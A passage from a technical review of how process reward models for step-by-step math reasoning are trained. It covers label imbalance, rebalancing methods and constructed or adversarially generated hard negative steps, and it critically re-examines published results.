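A second model can also correct the opposite imbalance. In *ReARTeR*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM for a system that answers questions by looking up documents over several steps. They found that Monte Carlo labelling gave most questions very high scores, but the labels on difficult questions were often all zero. When they were, the PRM got no examples of correct reasoning from those questions.

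Their procedure starts with five solutions per question. If some succeed and some fail, it searches the solutions for the first error. If all five fail, GPT-4o generates solutions instead. The researchers discard questions on which every solution succeeds and those on which GPT-4o also fails. Five failures are a rather weak sign that a question is beyond the first model, because a model that solves a question one time in ten still fails five times in a row 59% of the time.

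Adding GPT-4o mainly contributes correct steps on hard questions, which is almost the reverse of adding Abel-7B to GPT-3.5. But on a given problem, both additions supply the label that the first generator rarely produces. Sun, Wang and colleagues count a step as positive only if more than half of its continuations succeed, so their labels include more negatives than the usual hard rule would give. They obtained 167,716 training examples from 1,000 questions.

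An ablation replaced all of this with ordinary Monte Carlo data. Accuracy, measured by whether the response contained the right answer, was 0.4 to 2.2 points lower on four question sets with each of two policies. The drop was consistent but small for test sets of 500 questions or fewer, where 0.4 points is at most two answers. The ablation removed GPT-4o, the search for errors and the discarding of questions together, so it cannot show how much the stronger generator contributed.

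The search comes from OmegaPRM, which tries to balance the labels of a single generator. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, start with a wrong solution and sample eight continuations from its midpoint. If at least one reaches the right answer, they look for the first error in the second half. If none does, they look in the first half. They repeat this until one step remains.

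For a 16-step solution, binary search needs four tests instead of 16 and skips most of the correct steps. If the first error is equally likely at every position, labelling each step up to and including the error makes 12% of the labels negative. Binary search produces an average of two correct stretches and one incorrect step, which would make one third of the labels negative. But only stretches that are one step long become training examples, so this calculation doesn't determine the share in the finished set. In one example from Luo and colleagues, the error is in the seventh step, after correct stretches of four and two steps, neither of which becomes a training example. They claim in their abstract that the method balances positive and negative examples, but their main text gives no label shares.

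OmegaPRM also gives more weight to convincing mistakes. Among wrong solutions of equal length, one that continues from a point with a 90% success rate gets about 1.7 times the weight of one that continues from a point with a 10% success rate, not counting a bonus for less explored points. Luo and colleagues took the idea from OpenAI, which used the PRM's score to select convincing wrong answers, but they used the success rate instead.

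With a fine-tuned Gemini Pro as the policy, voting weighted by the OmegaPRM scores solved 69.4% of 500 MATH problems. A PRM trained on Gemini solutions with Monte Carlo labels on every step reached 67.2%, the same as unweighted voting. Both better label balance and the larger number of labels may have helped. The search produced 15 million labels with the same amount of computation that the ordinary method used to produce 200,000. Luo and colleagues trained on 1.5 million of them.

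| Training data | Who writes the steps | Who labels them | Negative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPO, Li, Liang and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Abel-7B and others | people | 29.6%, then 37.0% after duplication |
| Epic50k, Sun, Du and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B | two completers, averaged | about 50% |
| First Qwen set, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math, 7B and 72B | Qwen2.5-Math, in the generator's size | not given |
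| ReARTeR, Sun, Wang and colleagues | the first generator, then GPT-4o if it always fails | Monte Carlo, more than half must succeed | not given |

None of these descriptions breaks the labels down by generator, so they don't show how many of the negative labels each added model supplied.

### Comparisons that change one source

Two of the Qwen team's sets come closest to testing the effect of an extra generator. The first is the mixture of Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math solutions, and the second has 860,000 samples with solutions only from Qwen2-Math models. Qwen2.5-Math models completed the steps in both. The PRM trained with hard labels on the mixture had an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench, and the PRM trained on the second set had 40.1. In best-of-8 tests, average accuracy was 65.5% with the mixture and 65.9% with the second set.

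Zhang and colleagues did not design this as an ablation, and the sets probably differ in size. The generators are also closely related, so they may make similar mistakes. Still, the results show no sign that the second family of solutions helped. Changing the labeller had a much larger effect. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the steps of the same 860,000 samples directly, average F1 rose from 40.1 to 46.5. F1 was similar when they kept only the samples on which this judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed about the location of the error, about 40% of the data.

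Other comparisons change the kind of data along with its source. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) compares a PRM trained on about 345,000 solutions from PRM800K with one trained on those plus 55,000 from Mistral-PRM-Data. PRM800K has human labels, while Mistral-PRM-Data has Monte Carlo labels, which the researchers filtered with a DeepSeek model. A difference between the two PRMs could therefore come from the labelling as easily as from the new mistakes. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) reports substantial gains from adding planning problems to PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, especially outside mathematics. Because the added problems are from a different subject, the gains provide little evidence about the value of another model's mistakes on the same problems.

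A developer could also replace the strong generator with a weaker one. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write 84,098 solutions to questions from 14 subjects. A 70B model from the same family then looked for the first incorrect step in each solution and found one in 47,163 of them (56%). The researchers checked 60 of the flagged solutions and agreed with the labels for 70% of them, so the true share may be lower, but the small generator still produced many mistakes. They also had a language model insert errors into correct solutions, but this did not significantly improve the PRM.

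Llama 3.1 8B was also the policy in the main tests, so the PRM had trained on the kind of solutions it would score. If the policy is a much stronger model, a training set containing only an 8B model's solutions may not include the mistakes the policy makes. Training on solutions from both models avoids that gap, but if most of the incorrect steps come from the weaker one, the PRM can reduce its loss just by recognizing which model wrote a step.

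## The case for equalizing the labels already collected

A developer can also keep the same solutions and labels but change how much each label counts in training. Of the remedies for imbalance, this takes the fewest resources, since it requires neither another generator nor more labelling. The argument for it is that a model can do well on imbalanced data without learning to find mistakes. Xiong and colleagues, who trained a step judge with reinforcement learning, found that it could earn a high reward by answering "correct" most of the time. If the two labels were equally common, a judge that always answered "correct" would be right only half the time. Agrawal and colleagues argue that imbalance also makes it harder for ordinary cross-entropy to keep the scores of plausible wrong steps low.

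### Four ways to rebalance

Oversampling repeats the rare examples. For Athena, Wang and colleagues repeated whole solutions that contained an error. Repeating whole solutions suits a PRM that scores a solution in one pass, but it also repeats the correct steps in those solutions, which limits how balanced the labels can become. Suppose 21% of all labels are negative and half of all steps belong to faulty solutions. If each faulty solution appears twice, the negative share rises to 28%. If each appears ten times, the share rises to 38%, and no number of copies can raise it above 42%.

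Undersampling discards surplus examples of the common class. Xiong and colleagues trained a judge that evaluates one step at a time, so each training prompt consists of the problem, the earlier steps and the step to judge. They removed prompts from the larger class until the two classes were equal in size. With 70.2% positive labels, this discards 58% of the positive prompts and 40% of all prompts. A PRM that reads whole solutions needs the earlier steps as context, but some correct steps can be kept in the input and left out of the loss.

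Class weighting keeps every label and multiplies its loss by a weight that depends on its class:

$$L = -\sum_i\left[\,w_+\,y_i\log r_i + w_-\,(1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\right],\qquad w_+\propto\frac{1}{N_+},\quad w_-\propto\frac{1}{N_-}$$

Here $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative labels. With 98 positive labels and two negative ones, each negative label weighs 49 times as much as a positive one. *Fix-A-Step* (2022), a paper on image classification, gives the same rule for any number of classes. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) applies class weighting to a small classifier that detects wrong steps in medical reasoning. Wrong steps make up 26.0% of its training data and get a weight of 3, which brings them to about 51% of the total weight.

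In reinforcement learning, a developer can change the reward instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-class Imbalanced Training* (2022) gives a classifier a reward of $\lambda_k$ for a right answer on an example of class k and $-\lambda_k$ for a wrong one, with $\lambda_k$ inversely proportional to $N_k$, the number of examples in class k. If 98% of labels are positive, a judge that always answers "correct" then averages a reward of zero, because its gains on correct steps cancel its losses on incorrect ones. With a reward of 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one, it would average 0.98.

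Ma and colleagues used a simpler version for their judge of search-engine answers, adding a bonus when it recognized an incorrect sentence and a penalty when it missed one. Suppose a right answer normally earns 1, and the bonus and penalty are also 1. To maximize its expected reward, the judge should answer "incorrect" whenever the chance of an error is above 25%. Without the bonus and penalty, the cutoff would be 50%.

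### Why repeating and weighting are nearly the same

Take three correct steps that a PRM scores at 0.9 and one incorrect step that it scores at 0.6. Each correct step has a loss of 0.105, and the incorrect one has a loss of 0.916. Giving the incorrect step a weight of 3 and including it three times produce the same total:

$$3(0.105)+3\times 0.916 \;=\; 3(0.105)+0.916+0.916+0.916 \;\approx\; 3.06$$

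The average loss is 0.51 in both cases, because the total weight in the first and the number of items in the second are both six. The averages match for any k, since k copies of a step contribute k times its loss. Keeping one of the three correct steps at random also gives an average of 0.51, from a total loss of 1.02 over two steps.

The methods differ in practice because training uses small batches. If 2% of labels are negative, a random batch of 64 steps contains no negative label 27% of the time, however large the weight. When a negative label does appear, it dominates the update because its weight is 49. With 49 copies of each incorrect step, about half of a typical batch is negative, and the updates vary less. But the PRM trains on the same text repeatedly, and it may memorize those mistakes without learning to recognize similar ones. Copying also lengthens training, whereas discarding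 correct steps shortens it but loses any useful information in them.

### Small effects in supervised training

Wang and colleagues tested oversampling on Athena-5K, in which 21% of the labels are negative. They trained each PRM for one epoch, then used it to choose among eight Qwen2.5-VL-7B solutions to each of the 1,000 problems in MathVista, a set of math problems with images.

| Times each faulty solution appears | MathVista accuracy |
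|---|---|
| 1 | 74.8% |
| 2 | 75.2% |
| 5 | 75.2% |
| 10 | 74.9% |

The largest gain is four problems in 1,000. These accuracies are averages of five runs, but without the spread between runs it is hard to say whether the gain is real. On WeMath, another set of problems with images, doubling the faulty solutions raised the score from 46.2 to 46.4. Wang and colleagues' other choices mattered more on MathVista. Filtering the labels for agreement between two completers added 1.0 to 1.2 points, and starting from an outcome reward model added 0.7. Repeating solutions also gives the PRM more training, which could account for some of the gain. Repeating the same number of randomly chosen solutions would have tested this.

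The 0.3-point drop back to 74.9% at ten copies would be expected if the PRM had begun to memorize the faulty solutions, but it is too small to establish that.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, tested undersampling on a different kind of PRM. They needed only a right or wrong label for each whole solution. Their reward is

$$r(\mathbf{y})=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\mathbf{y})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathbf{y})}$$

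where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the trained model gives to solution $\mathbf{y}$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ is a constant. The logarithm of a solution's probability is a sum over its tokens, so each step contributes its own part of the reward, and that part serves as the step's score. The imbalance in this experiment is therefore between right and wrong solutions.

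Their training set had 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained with cross-entropy on all the solutions and on two balanced versions of the set. For the first, they discarded random solutions from the larger class until the whole set was balanced. For the second, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions within each problem. The table gives accuracy on 500 MATH problems for three policies, averaged over best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64.

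| Training solutions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 23.6% | 53.3% | 68.3% | 48.4% |
| Balanced over the whole set | 22.9% | 53.1% | 67.5% | 47.8% |
| Balanced within each problem | 22.1% | 54.1% | 70.9% | 49.0% |

Balancing the whole set made the result slightly worse with every policy, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that discarding data this way can be harmful. Balancing within each problem raised the average by 0.6 points, but the improvement came mainly from the 70B policy, and accuracy with Mistral fell by 1.5 points. The comparison gives some support to the idea that balance within each problem matters more than overall balance, because it prevents a PRM from predicting the label from the problem's difficulty. But balancing within each problem also excludes every problem whose eight solutions are all right or all wrong,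 so part of its advantage could come from removing problems that are too easy or too hard.

The imbalance may also have been mild. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 44.6% of the MATH test problems on the first attempt. If the training problems were about as hard, the two classes were already nearly equal in size, and neither method had much to correct.

Yuan and colleagues also found that removing near-duplicate solutions lowered average accuracy by about two points. They infer that repeated solutions remain useful until performance levels off. This mildly supports oversampling, but oversampling produces exact copies, which are easier to memorize than near-duplicates generated separately.

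### Large effects in reinforcement learning

Xiong and colleagues' judge writes an analysis of a step and then a verdict of positive or negative. Its reward is 1 if the verdict matches the Monte Carlo label and 0 otherwise. They trained a 7B judge with and without balanced prompts under three labelling rules: the hard rule, the ratio rule and a rule that accounts for progress. The ratio rule compares success rates before and after the step. The third rule adds to the success rate a term based on how the step changes the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds.

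The next table gives their ProcessBench results. The accuracies are averages over the benchmark's four problem sets, and F1 is the average of the four F1 scores.

| Labelling rule | Training prompts | Accuracy on faulty solutions | Accuracy on error-free solutions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Balanced | 55.0% | 52.9% | 53.8 |
| Hard | Unbalanced | 28.4% | 68.7% | 40.0 |
| Ratio | Balanced | 58.9% | 62.8% | 60.5 |
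| Ratio | Unbalanced | 35.8% | 72.8% | 47.9 |
| Success rate plus progress | Balanced | 63.9% | 60.3% | 61.9 |
| Success rate plus progress | Unbalanced | 38.2% | 70.3% | 49.4 |

Without balancing, the judge found far fewer first errors and accepted more of the error-free solutions. Xiong and colleagues say that the bias towards "correct" grew during training and led to instability and eventually collapse, and they call balancing essential for stable reinforcement learning. For the ratio rule, balancing mattered as much as having the judge write out its analysis before its verdict, since the judge scored 47.9 when either one was removed.

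Besides becoming more willing to answer "correct", the unbalanced judges probably also became worse at telling right steps from wrong ones. On Omni-MATH, one of the two olympiad-level sets, they were less accurate on error-free solutions too, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. If they had only become more willing to answer "correct", they should have done better on these solutions.

Balancing may also have had a drawback. With the hard rule, the judge was only slightly more accurate on held-out steps than an ordinary supervised classifier. Xiong and colleagues suspect that removing so many positive prompts made the training data too different from the test data.

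Ma and colleagues tested the asymmetric reward on even more imbalanced data, in which 86.75% of the training sentences were correct. They compared three ways of training a supervised judge further with reinforcement learning. Rewarding only correct verdicts made the judge worse than the supervised version at labelling incorrect sentences and at finding the worst answer to a query. Adding a reward for judging whether a sentence agreed with its supporting documents helped only with finding the worst answer. With the bonus for catching errors and the penalty for missing them, the judge beat the supervised version on both measures.

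The final improvement was small. F1 on incorrect sentences rose from 0.338 to 0.345, and the rate of finding the worst answer rose from 0.364 to 0.369, or about one query in the test set of 214. Ma and colleagues also selected checkpoints by this rate, so that difference means little. The trend during training is better evidence for the asymmetric reward. F1 on incorrect sentences rose steadily with the bonus and penalty and fell steadily in both runs without them.

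### Why balancing mattered more in some tests

The size of the imbalance doesn't explain the difference between Athena and StepWiser. Athena-5K was 79% positive, and oversampling barely changed the result. Xiong and colleagues report 70.2% positive labels for the hard rule and 56.5% for the ratio rule in the data for their 1.5B model. The shares for the 7B model may be higher, but the loss of F1 was similar under all three rules, between 12.5 and 13.8 points, which doesn't suggest that the loss depended closely on the share of positive labels.

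The training method probably matters more. Suppose a model gives an incorrect step a probability $r = 0.95$ of being correct. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the raw output is 0.95, close to its maximum, so the rare negative labels have a strong effect where the model is most wrong. With a plain reward of 1 or 0, the expected reward is $1-r$ and its gradient has size $r(1-r)$, or about 0.05, so a confidently wrong model gets very little correction.

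GRPO, the training algorithm Xiong and colleagues used, has a related weakness. It learns from differences between the rewards for the four responses the judge writes to each prompt. If each response has a 95% chance of accepting an incorrect step, all four accept it 81% of the time, and the update for that prompt is then zero. Xiong and colleagues found that identical verdicts stopped progress after about 200 training steps in early runs. They changed the algorithm to encourage more varied responses, but the judges trained on unbalanced labels still developed a strong bias.

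Ma and colleagues also used GRPO, so reinforcement learning doesn't always make imbalance this damaging. Their judge had already learned from human labels, whereas Xiong and colleagues' judge started from the model that wrote the solutions, without supervised training as a judge. Ma and colleagues also used a learning rate one twentieth of Xiong and colleagues'. Both differences would limit how far a bias could develop.

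The choice of measure also makes the two results look further apart. Best-of-N depends only on how the PRM ranks solutions. In an ideal PRM, extra weight on negative labels lowers the step scores but preserves their order. Wang and colleagues ranked solutions by their lowest step score, so the same solutions would still be chosen. On ProcessBench, the model must classify each step as correct or incorrect, and the F1 score is a harmonic mean, which penalizes a model that does well on only one kind of solution. Without balancing, the simple average of the model's two accuracies fell by 5 to 8 points, while F1 fell by about 13.

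None of these experiments varied the training method while keeping the data and the measure fixed. Xiong and colleagues did not train their supervised classifier both with and without balancing, and they tested only balanced judges in guided search. A developer of a supervised PRM can get much of the effect of rebalancing by raising, after training, the score a step needs to be accepted. A judge that gives only a verdict has no score to adjust, so its developer has more reason to balance the data or the reward before training.

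## The case for constructing difficult incorrect steps

Rebalancing gives more weight to the incorrect steps a developer already has. If the PRM already scores most of them near zero, the extra weight changes little, because those steps barely affect the cross-entropy gradient. A training set can therefore contain equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps and still lack hard negatives, which are incorrect steps plausible enough to get a high score.

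A strong generator makes few difficult incorrect steps on its own, so some researchers construct them. Agrawal and colleagues make the most detailed case for this. Their training method, PRISM, uses later steps of a solution as incorrect continuations of its earlier part and trains the PRM to rank steps against each other.

### Lenient and strict PRMs

Agrawal and colleagues argue that PRMs give too much credit to plausible mistakes, a tendency they call overcredit bias. They attribute it to the surplus of correct steps in datasets such as PRM800K, together with cross-entropy training. Their evidence is a table of results on PRMBench, a benchmark in which a language model inserted mistakes into correct solutions. The averages in the fourth column were added for this report.

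| Model | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps rejected | Average of the two | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.36% | 30.66% | 63.0% | 65.5 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 58.4% | 60.0 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.29% | 50.89% | 67.1% | 64.3 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.25% | 73.92% | 63.1% | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 70.6% | 66.8 |

Four of the five models accept correct steps much more reliably than they reject incorrect ones. GenPRM-7B shows the opposite pattern and rejects almost half of the correct steps. Its average nearly matches Qwen-PRM-7B's, so the two may differ mainly in how readily they reject steps.

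The table doesn't show that label imbalance causes the leniency. GPT-4o accepts 42% of the incorrect steps even though it is a general-purpose model, not a PRM trained on step labels. Qwen-PRM-7B learned from labels that other models generated, so the proportions in PRM800K are weak evidence about its training.

### Training on pairs

PRISM trains on pairs of steps that continue the same partial solution, one correct and one incorrect. If their scores are $r^+$ and $r^-$, the loss for the pair is

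$$L=-\log\sigma(r^+-r^-),\qquad \sigma(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The loss depends only on the margin, $m=r^+-r^-$. Cross-entropy, which Agrawal and colleagues call a pointwise loss, instead independently pushes the correct step's score towards 1 and the incorrect step's score towards 0.

Two of their examples show how cross-entropy loss and pairwise loss differ. In the first, the correct step scores 0.85 and the incorrect one 0.80, so the ranking is right. In the second, the correct step scores 0.40 and the incorrect one 0.45, so the ranking is wrong. The cross-entropy loss is higher for the correctly ranked pair (1.77 versus 1.51), while the pairwise loss is higher for the incorrectly ranked pair (0.72 versus 0.67).

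Agrawal and colleagues justify the pairwise loss by how reinforcement learning uses the scores. In the standard setup, a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, and the best policy's preference between two continuations depends only on the difference between their rewards. This argument covers steps that share a prefix. Best-of-N compares whole solutions with different prefixes, so the absolute scores matter too. The pairwise loss doesn't determine them, since adding 0.1 to both scores in a pair leaves the loss unchanged.

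The idea of ranking steps is older than PRISM. Xie and colleagues credit it to Li and Li, whose Process Q-value Model learns the relative order of the steps in a solution.

### Later steps as incorrect ones

Agrawal and colleagues built about 26,000 pairs from the positive, negative and neutral labels in PRM800K. To get more, they took a later step from a solution and treated it as an incorrect continuation at an earlier point in the same solution. For example, in a solution to a quadratic equation, the line that states the root serves as the incorrect step at a point before the equation is simplified. This procedure, which they call temporal lookahead, raised the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels.

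The argument for this method over the alternatives is that steps from other problems would be too easy to reject, edited steps might contain superficial clues, and mistakes written by an adversarial model would need extra computation and checking. No experiments are given to support this argument.

The later step is often true, though, and the solution can still succeed after it, so it would count as positive under both of the usual meanings of a positive label. It only lacks support from the steps before it. That is a fault in a proof, but a capable policy may also skip routine algebra without making a mistake, and a PRM trained this way could penalize the policy for doing so.

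PRISM also orders the pairs from easy to hard, measuring difficulty by the margin between the two scores. Training starts with margins of 0.5 to 1 and ends with margins of 0.1 to 0.2. Agrawal and colleagues discard pairs with a negative margin because they consider them too difficult to learn from reliably. The four stages contain 12,000 of the original pairs, or 132,000 pairs with lookahead.

PRISM's filtering weakens the claim that it trains on hard negatives. In 75,000 of the 132,000 pairs, the correct step scores at least 0.5 higher than the incorrect one. The discarded pairs include every case in which the PRM scores the incorrect step higher, which is the kind of mistake OpenAI selected for.

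The loss doesn't concentrate much on the harder pairs either. If it uses the same scores between 0 and 1 as the curriculum, the gradient with respect to the margin has size 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.50 at a margin of 0. A pair that the PRM cannot rank therefore gets less than twice the weight of one it ranks perfectly.

### What changed on PRMBench

Agrawal and colleagues started from Qwen-PRM-7B and trained it further in four ways.

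| Further training of Qwen-PRM-7B | False positive rate | False negative rate | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.34% | 4.27% | 65.5 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.13% | 7.10% | 67.0 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs, easy to hard | 60.58% | 7.20% | 67.3 |
| Pointwise loss, 132,000 pairs | 67.00% | 6.00% | 65.6 |
| PRISM: pairwise loss, 132,000 pairs, easy to hard | 47.13% | 12.69% | 68.0 |

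With PRISM, the false positive rate fell by 22 percentage points and the false negative rate rose by eight. Agrawal and colleagues consider this a good trade, partly because of a theorem that false positives limit how well best-of-N can perform. But their counts and precision figures imply that PRMBench has about 80,000 correct steps and only 13,000 incorrect ones. PRISM therefore rejects about 2,900 more incorrect steps but also between 6,000 and 7,000 more correct ones, and overall accuracy falls from about 87% to 82%.

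On its own, the easy-to-hard order lowered the false positive rate by only half a percentage point on the 12,000 pairs. The later stages mostly made the PRM stricter. When Agrawal and colleagues applied the method to ReasonEval-7B, the last stage lowered the false positive rate from 66.8% to 61.7% and raised the false negative rate from 9.9% to 13.6%, while PRMScore stayed at 62.3.

PRMBench also reports scores for different kinds of fault. The average for soundness, which covers the false statements and contradictions that most PRMs are meant to catch, was 71.0 both before and after training with PRISM. The largest improvement was in simplicity, which covers redundant steps and circular reasoning. Its average rose from 52.1 to 59.7.

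Lookahead could help explain the simplicity score because it teaches the PRM to reject conclusions that come too early, but the score had already reached 57.8 with the 12,000 original pairs. Part of that earlier score may come from neutral labels in PRM800K. If Agrawal and colleagues used some neutral steps as the incorrect half of a pair, the PRM would learn to score correct but redundant steps lower.

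### Do equal counts change little?

They trained Qwen-PRM-7B further on identical paired data, once with a pointwise loss and once with a pairwise loss. Each pair has one correct and one incorrect step, so the labels in the pointwise run were balanced. The false positive rate fell from 69.34% to 67.26% with the pointwise loss and to 61.75% with the pairwise loss. The drop of only 2.1 points in the pointwise run, compared with 7.6 in the pairwise run, suggests that balancing the labels does little on its own to reduce false positives.

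The same result also counts against hard negatives on their own, because the pointwise run used the same incorrect steps. Adding the lookahead steps didn't help the pointwise run either, and its false positive rate was still 67.00% with 132,000 pairs. With the pairwise loss and the easy-to-hard order, the larger set lowered the rate from 60.58% to 47.13%. The constructed steps therefore seem to help only when combined with the pairwise loss. Agrawal and colleagues don't report a run with the same loss and equally many easy incorrect steps, which they would need to show that difficulty matters.

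Every run also started from a PRM already trained on a large amount of other data. Brief further training on balanced labels may not undo a bias learned over the whole of the original training. Balancing the data from the start could have a larger effect, as it did when Xiong and colleagues trained their judge with reinforcement learning.

The fixed threshold also complicates the comparison, because the pairwise loss can lower both scores in a pair and so reduce false positives without changing the ranking. PRISM's false negative rate was twice that of the pointwise run on the larger set, so some of its advantage may come from lower scores overall. Agrawal and colleagues plot both error rates at many thresholds, and PRISM does better than the original Qwen-PRM-7B. That is good evidence of better ranking on PRMBench, but the plot omits the PRM trained with the pointwise loss.

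They also offer a proof that pairwise training gives fewer false positives at any given true positive rate. It assumes that pairwise training raises the scores of correct steps and lowers those of incorrect steps by the same amount. If that were true, the PRM could not reject more correct steps at the same threshold. But the false negative rate rose from 4.27% to 7.10% with the pairwise loss, so the assumption doesn't fit their results.

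### ProcessBench, search and reinforcement learning

PRISM made little difference to F1 on ProcessBench, whose mistakes are natural rather than edited. The table compares the original PRM with PRISM after its third and last reported training stage.

| Problem set | First errors found | Error-free solutions accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.0% → 73.4% | 96.4% → 93.8% | 81.8 → 82.4 |
| MATH | 67.0% → 72.6% | 91.1% → 82.0% | 77.2 → 77.0 |
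| OlympiadBench | 54.6% → 58.5% | 85.5% → 72.6% | 66.7 → 64.8 |
| Omni-MATH | 54.8% → 57.8% | 83.4% → 72.6% | 66.1 → 64.8 |

These column headings depend on an interpretation. Agrawal and colleagues label the first two columns as true positive and true negative rates and write that the true positive rate falls, although it rises in their table. The numbers make sense if the table counts errors as the positive class. The Omni-MATH columns also seem to be in the wrong order, because the original table lists 66.1 as the true negative rate, but 66.1 is the harmonic mean of 54.8 and 83.4.

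On this reading, PRISM finds 2 to 6 points more of the first errors but accepts 3 to 13 points fewer of the error-free solutions. The average F1 falls by 0.7 points. PRMBench is also closer to PRISM's training data, because PRMBench's edited solutions and PRISM's pairs both come from PRM800K.

The search results are more favourable. Agrawal and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 33% in best-of-N and 22% in guided beam search, on mathematics and programming problems. They chose between answers by adding up the PRM's scores for all the solutions that reached each one. The best-of-N gains were larger when the policy was a Llama model than when it came from the same Qwen family as the PRM. But the mathematics tests were small, with only 100 MATH problems. The main comparison was also with the original Qwen-PRM-7B, so the results don't separate the effect of the constructed steps from that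 of the new loss.

In reinforcement learning, the effect varied between test sets. Agrawal and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-1.5B policies, one with rewards from each PRM. The PRISM policy was more accurate on GSM8K (42.53% against 31.16%), AMC competition problems (9.64% against 3.61%) and MATH-500 (15.80% against 14.20%). It was less accurate on OlympiadBench (4.00% against 5.04%) and Minerva (5.88% against 6.25%), and neither policy solved any AIME problem. The largest gain was on GSM8K, which tests school arithmetic, and the paper reports no repeated runs to show how much of it is due to chance.

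### Training a model to write convincing mistakes

PRISM can reuse only what is already in its solutions. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, instead train a second model to write mistakes that the current PRM accepts. In their method, APRM, this model rewrites a correct step from a reference solution in the MATH training set. The second model and the PRM both start from Llama-3.1-8B.

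The error-writing model gets a reward of 1 if its step is wrong and the PRM accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the PRM rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. Even a mistake that the PRM catches therefore scores higher than a correct step. The PRM gets 1 for judging a step correctly and −1 for misjudging it. The two models take turns, each training for five updates while the other stays fixed.

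In one example, the error-writing model's mistakes became subtler with training. A die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all odd numbers on the die double, and if it is even, all even numbers halve. The task is to find the probability of a 2 on the second roll. After 500 training steps, the model miscounted the odd faces. After 3,000, it correctly found a probability of 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but then took their simple average, 1/4. The right answer is the weighted average, 2/9, because an even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one.

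Juneja and colleagues use a program to decide whether a rewritten step in the game is wrong by comparing it with the reference step. The program first checks that the new step is similar in length and wording without being a copy. It then tests whether the algebra and numbers still agree, and looks for illegal operations and inconsistent units. The program could mislabel a step that states a different but true result, and the paper doesn't report how often people agree with its decisions.

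Other safeguards keep the training stable. A penalty discourages both models from moving far from their starting point, and a bonus for varied output keeps the error-writing model from repeating one type of successful error. Half of the PRM's training steps are correct reference steps, and the other half are mistakes from current and earlier versions of the error-writing model, so that the PRM can still catch the old ones. The optimizer also uses the previous gradient, which reduces cycling between the two models. With GPT-OSS-20B as the policy, removing the bonus for variety lowered average accuracy from 85.2% to 80.9%, and replacing the optimizer lowered it to 79.2%.

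Juneja and colleagues prove that an idealized version of the game converges to an equilibrium, where neither model could gain by changing its behaviour alone. The proof concerns the models' output probabilities, not the weights of a neural network, and they explicitly don't claim to find the equilibrium in practice.

They tested APRM by using it to guide four policies on five sets of problems. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over ReST-MCTS, the strongest other trained PRM, and 5.3 points on JEEBench, which they treat as out of distribution. In their results table, however, the plain average over all sets and policies is only 2.3 points higher with APRM, and the gain on JEEBench is 3.1. The table does show a gain of about 5.2 points on OlympiadBench, so the paper may name the wrong set. On MATH-500, which is closest to the training data, APRM never beat ReST-MCTS and was up to 1.8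 points worse.

The baseline most relevant to constructed mistakes is labeled "Hard Neg." in the table. The paper doesn't explain it, but the name suggests a fixed set of hard negatives. Juneja and colleagues tested it with two policies, and by the same plain average it scored 3.3 and 5.6 points below APRM. It also scored below ReST-MCTS with both policies. If the baseline did use a fixed set, difficult mistakes were useful only when they adapted to the PRM.

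APRM's gains in reinforcement learning were more even than PRISM's. On all five sets, a Gemma-3-12B policy trained with APRM's scores did better than one trained with ReST-MCTS, by 2.0 to 7.0 points. The reward was the sum of the step scores plus a reward for the final answer. This sum favours solutions with more steps, but the paper doesn't compare solution lengths.

The error-writing model also limits what the PRM can learn. APRM often missed theorems applied outside their conditions, and Juneja and colleagues suspect that an 8B model struggles to write such mistakes. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B applied the alternating series test to

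$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{(-1)^{\lfloor\sqrt n\rfloor}}{\sqrt n}$$

The test doesn't apply because the signs don't alternate from term to term, but APRM accepted the step. The series diverges, since each run of terms with the same sign adds up to about 2 in absolute value, but the comment in the paper says that it converges conditionally. People also find subtle mistakes hard to label.

### Changing one step

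A simpler method is to change a single step in a correct solution. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, do this for problems with images. They take a solution by the current policy that reached the right answer and have a stronger language model rewrite exactly one step, leaving the others unchanged. They prefer this to using the policy's own failed solutions, which may contain several errors that affect each other.

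Each pair of solutions is used in two exercises, one where the model must detect and locate the error and one where it must pick the correct version. These exercises train the policy itself, since StructReward has no separate PRM. In an ablation with a 4B model, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 64.4% with the rewritten solutions and 63.0% without them. Accuracy was higher with them on every benchmark, but Li and colleagues ran each version only once and warn against drawing strong conclusions from small differences.

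Li and colleagues automatically check that exactly one step changed materially and that the program can still parse the solution, but they don't check that the new step is wrong, so a rewrite could replace one valid step with another. The original solution may also contain a faulty step, because they select solutions only by final answer.

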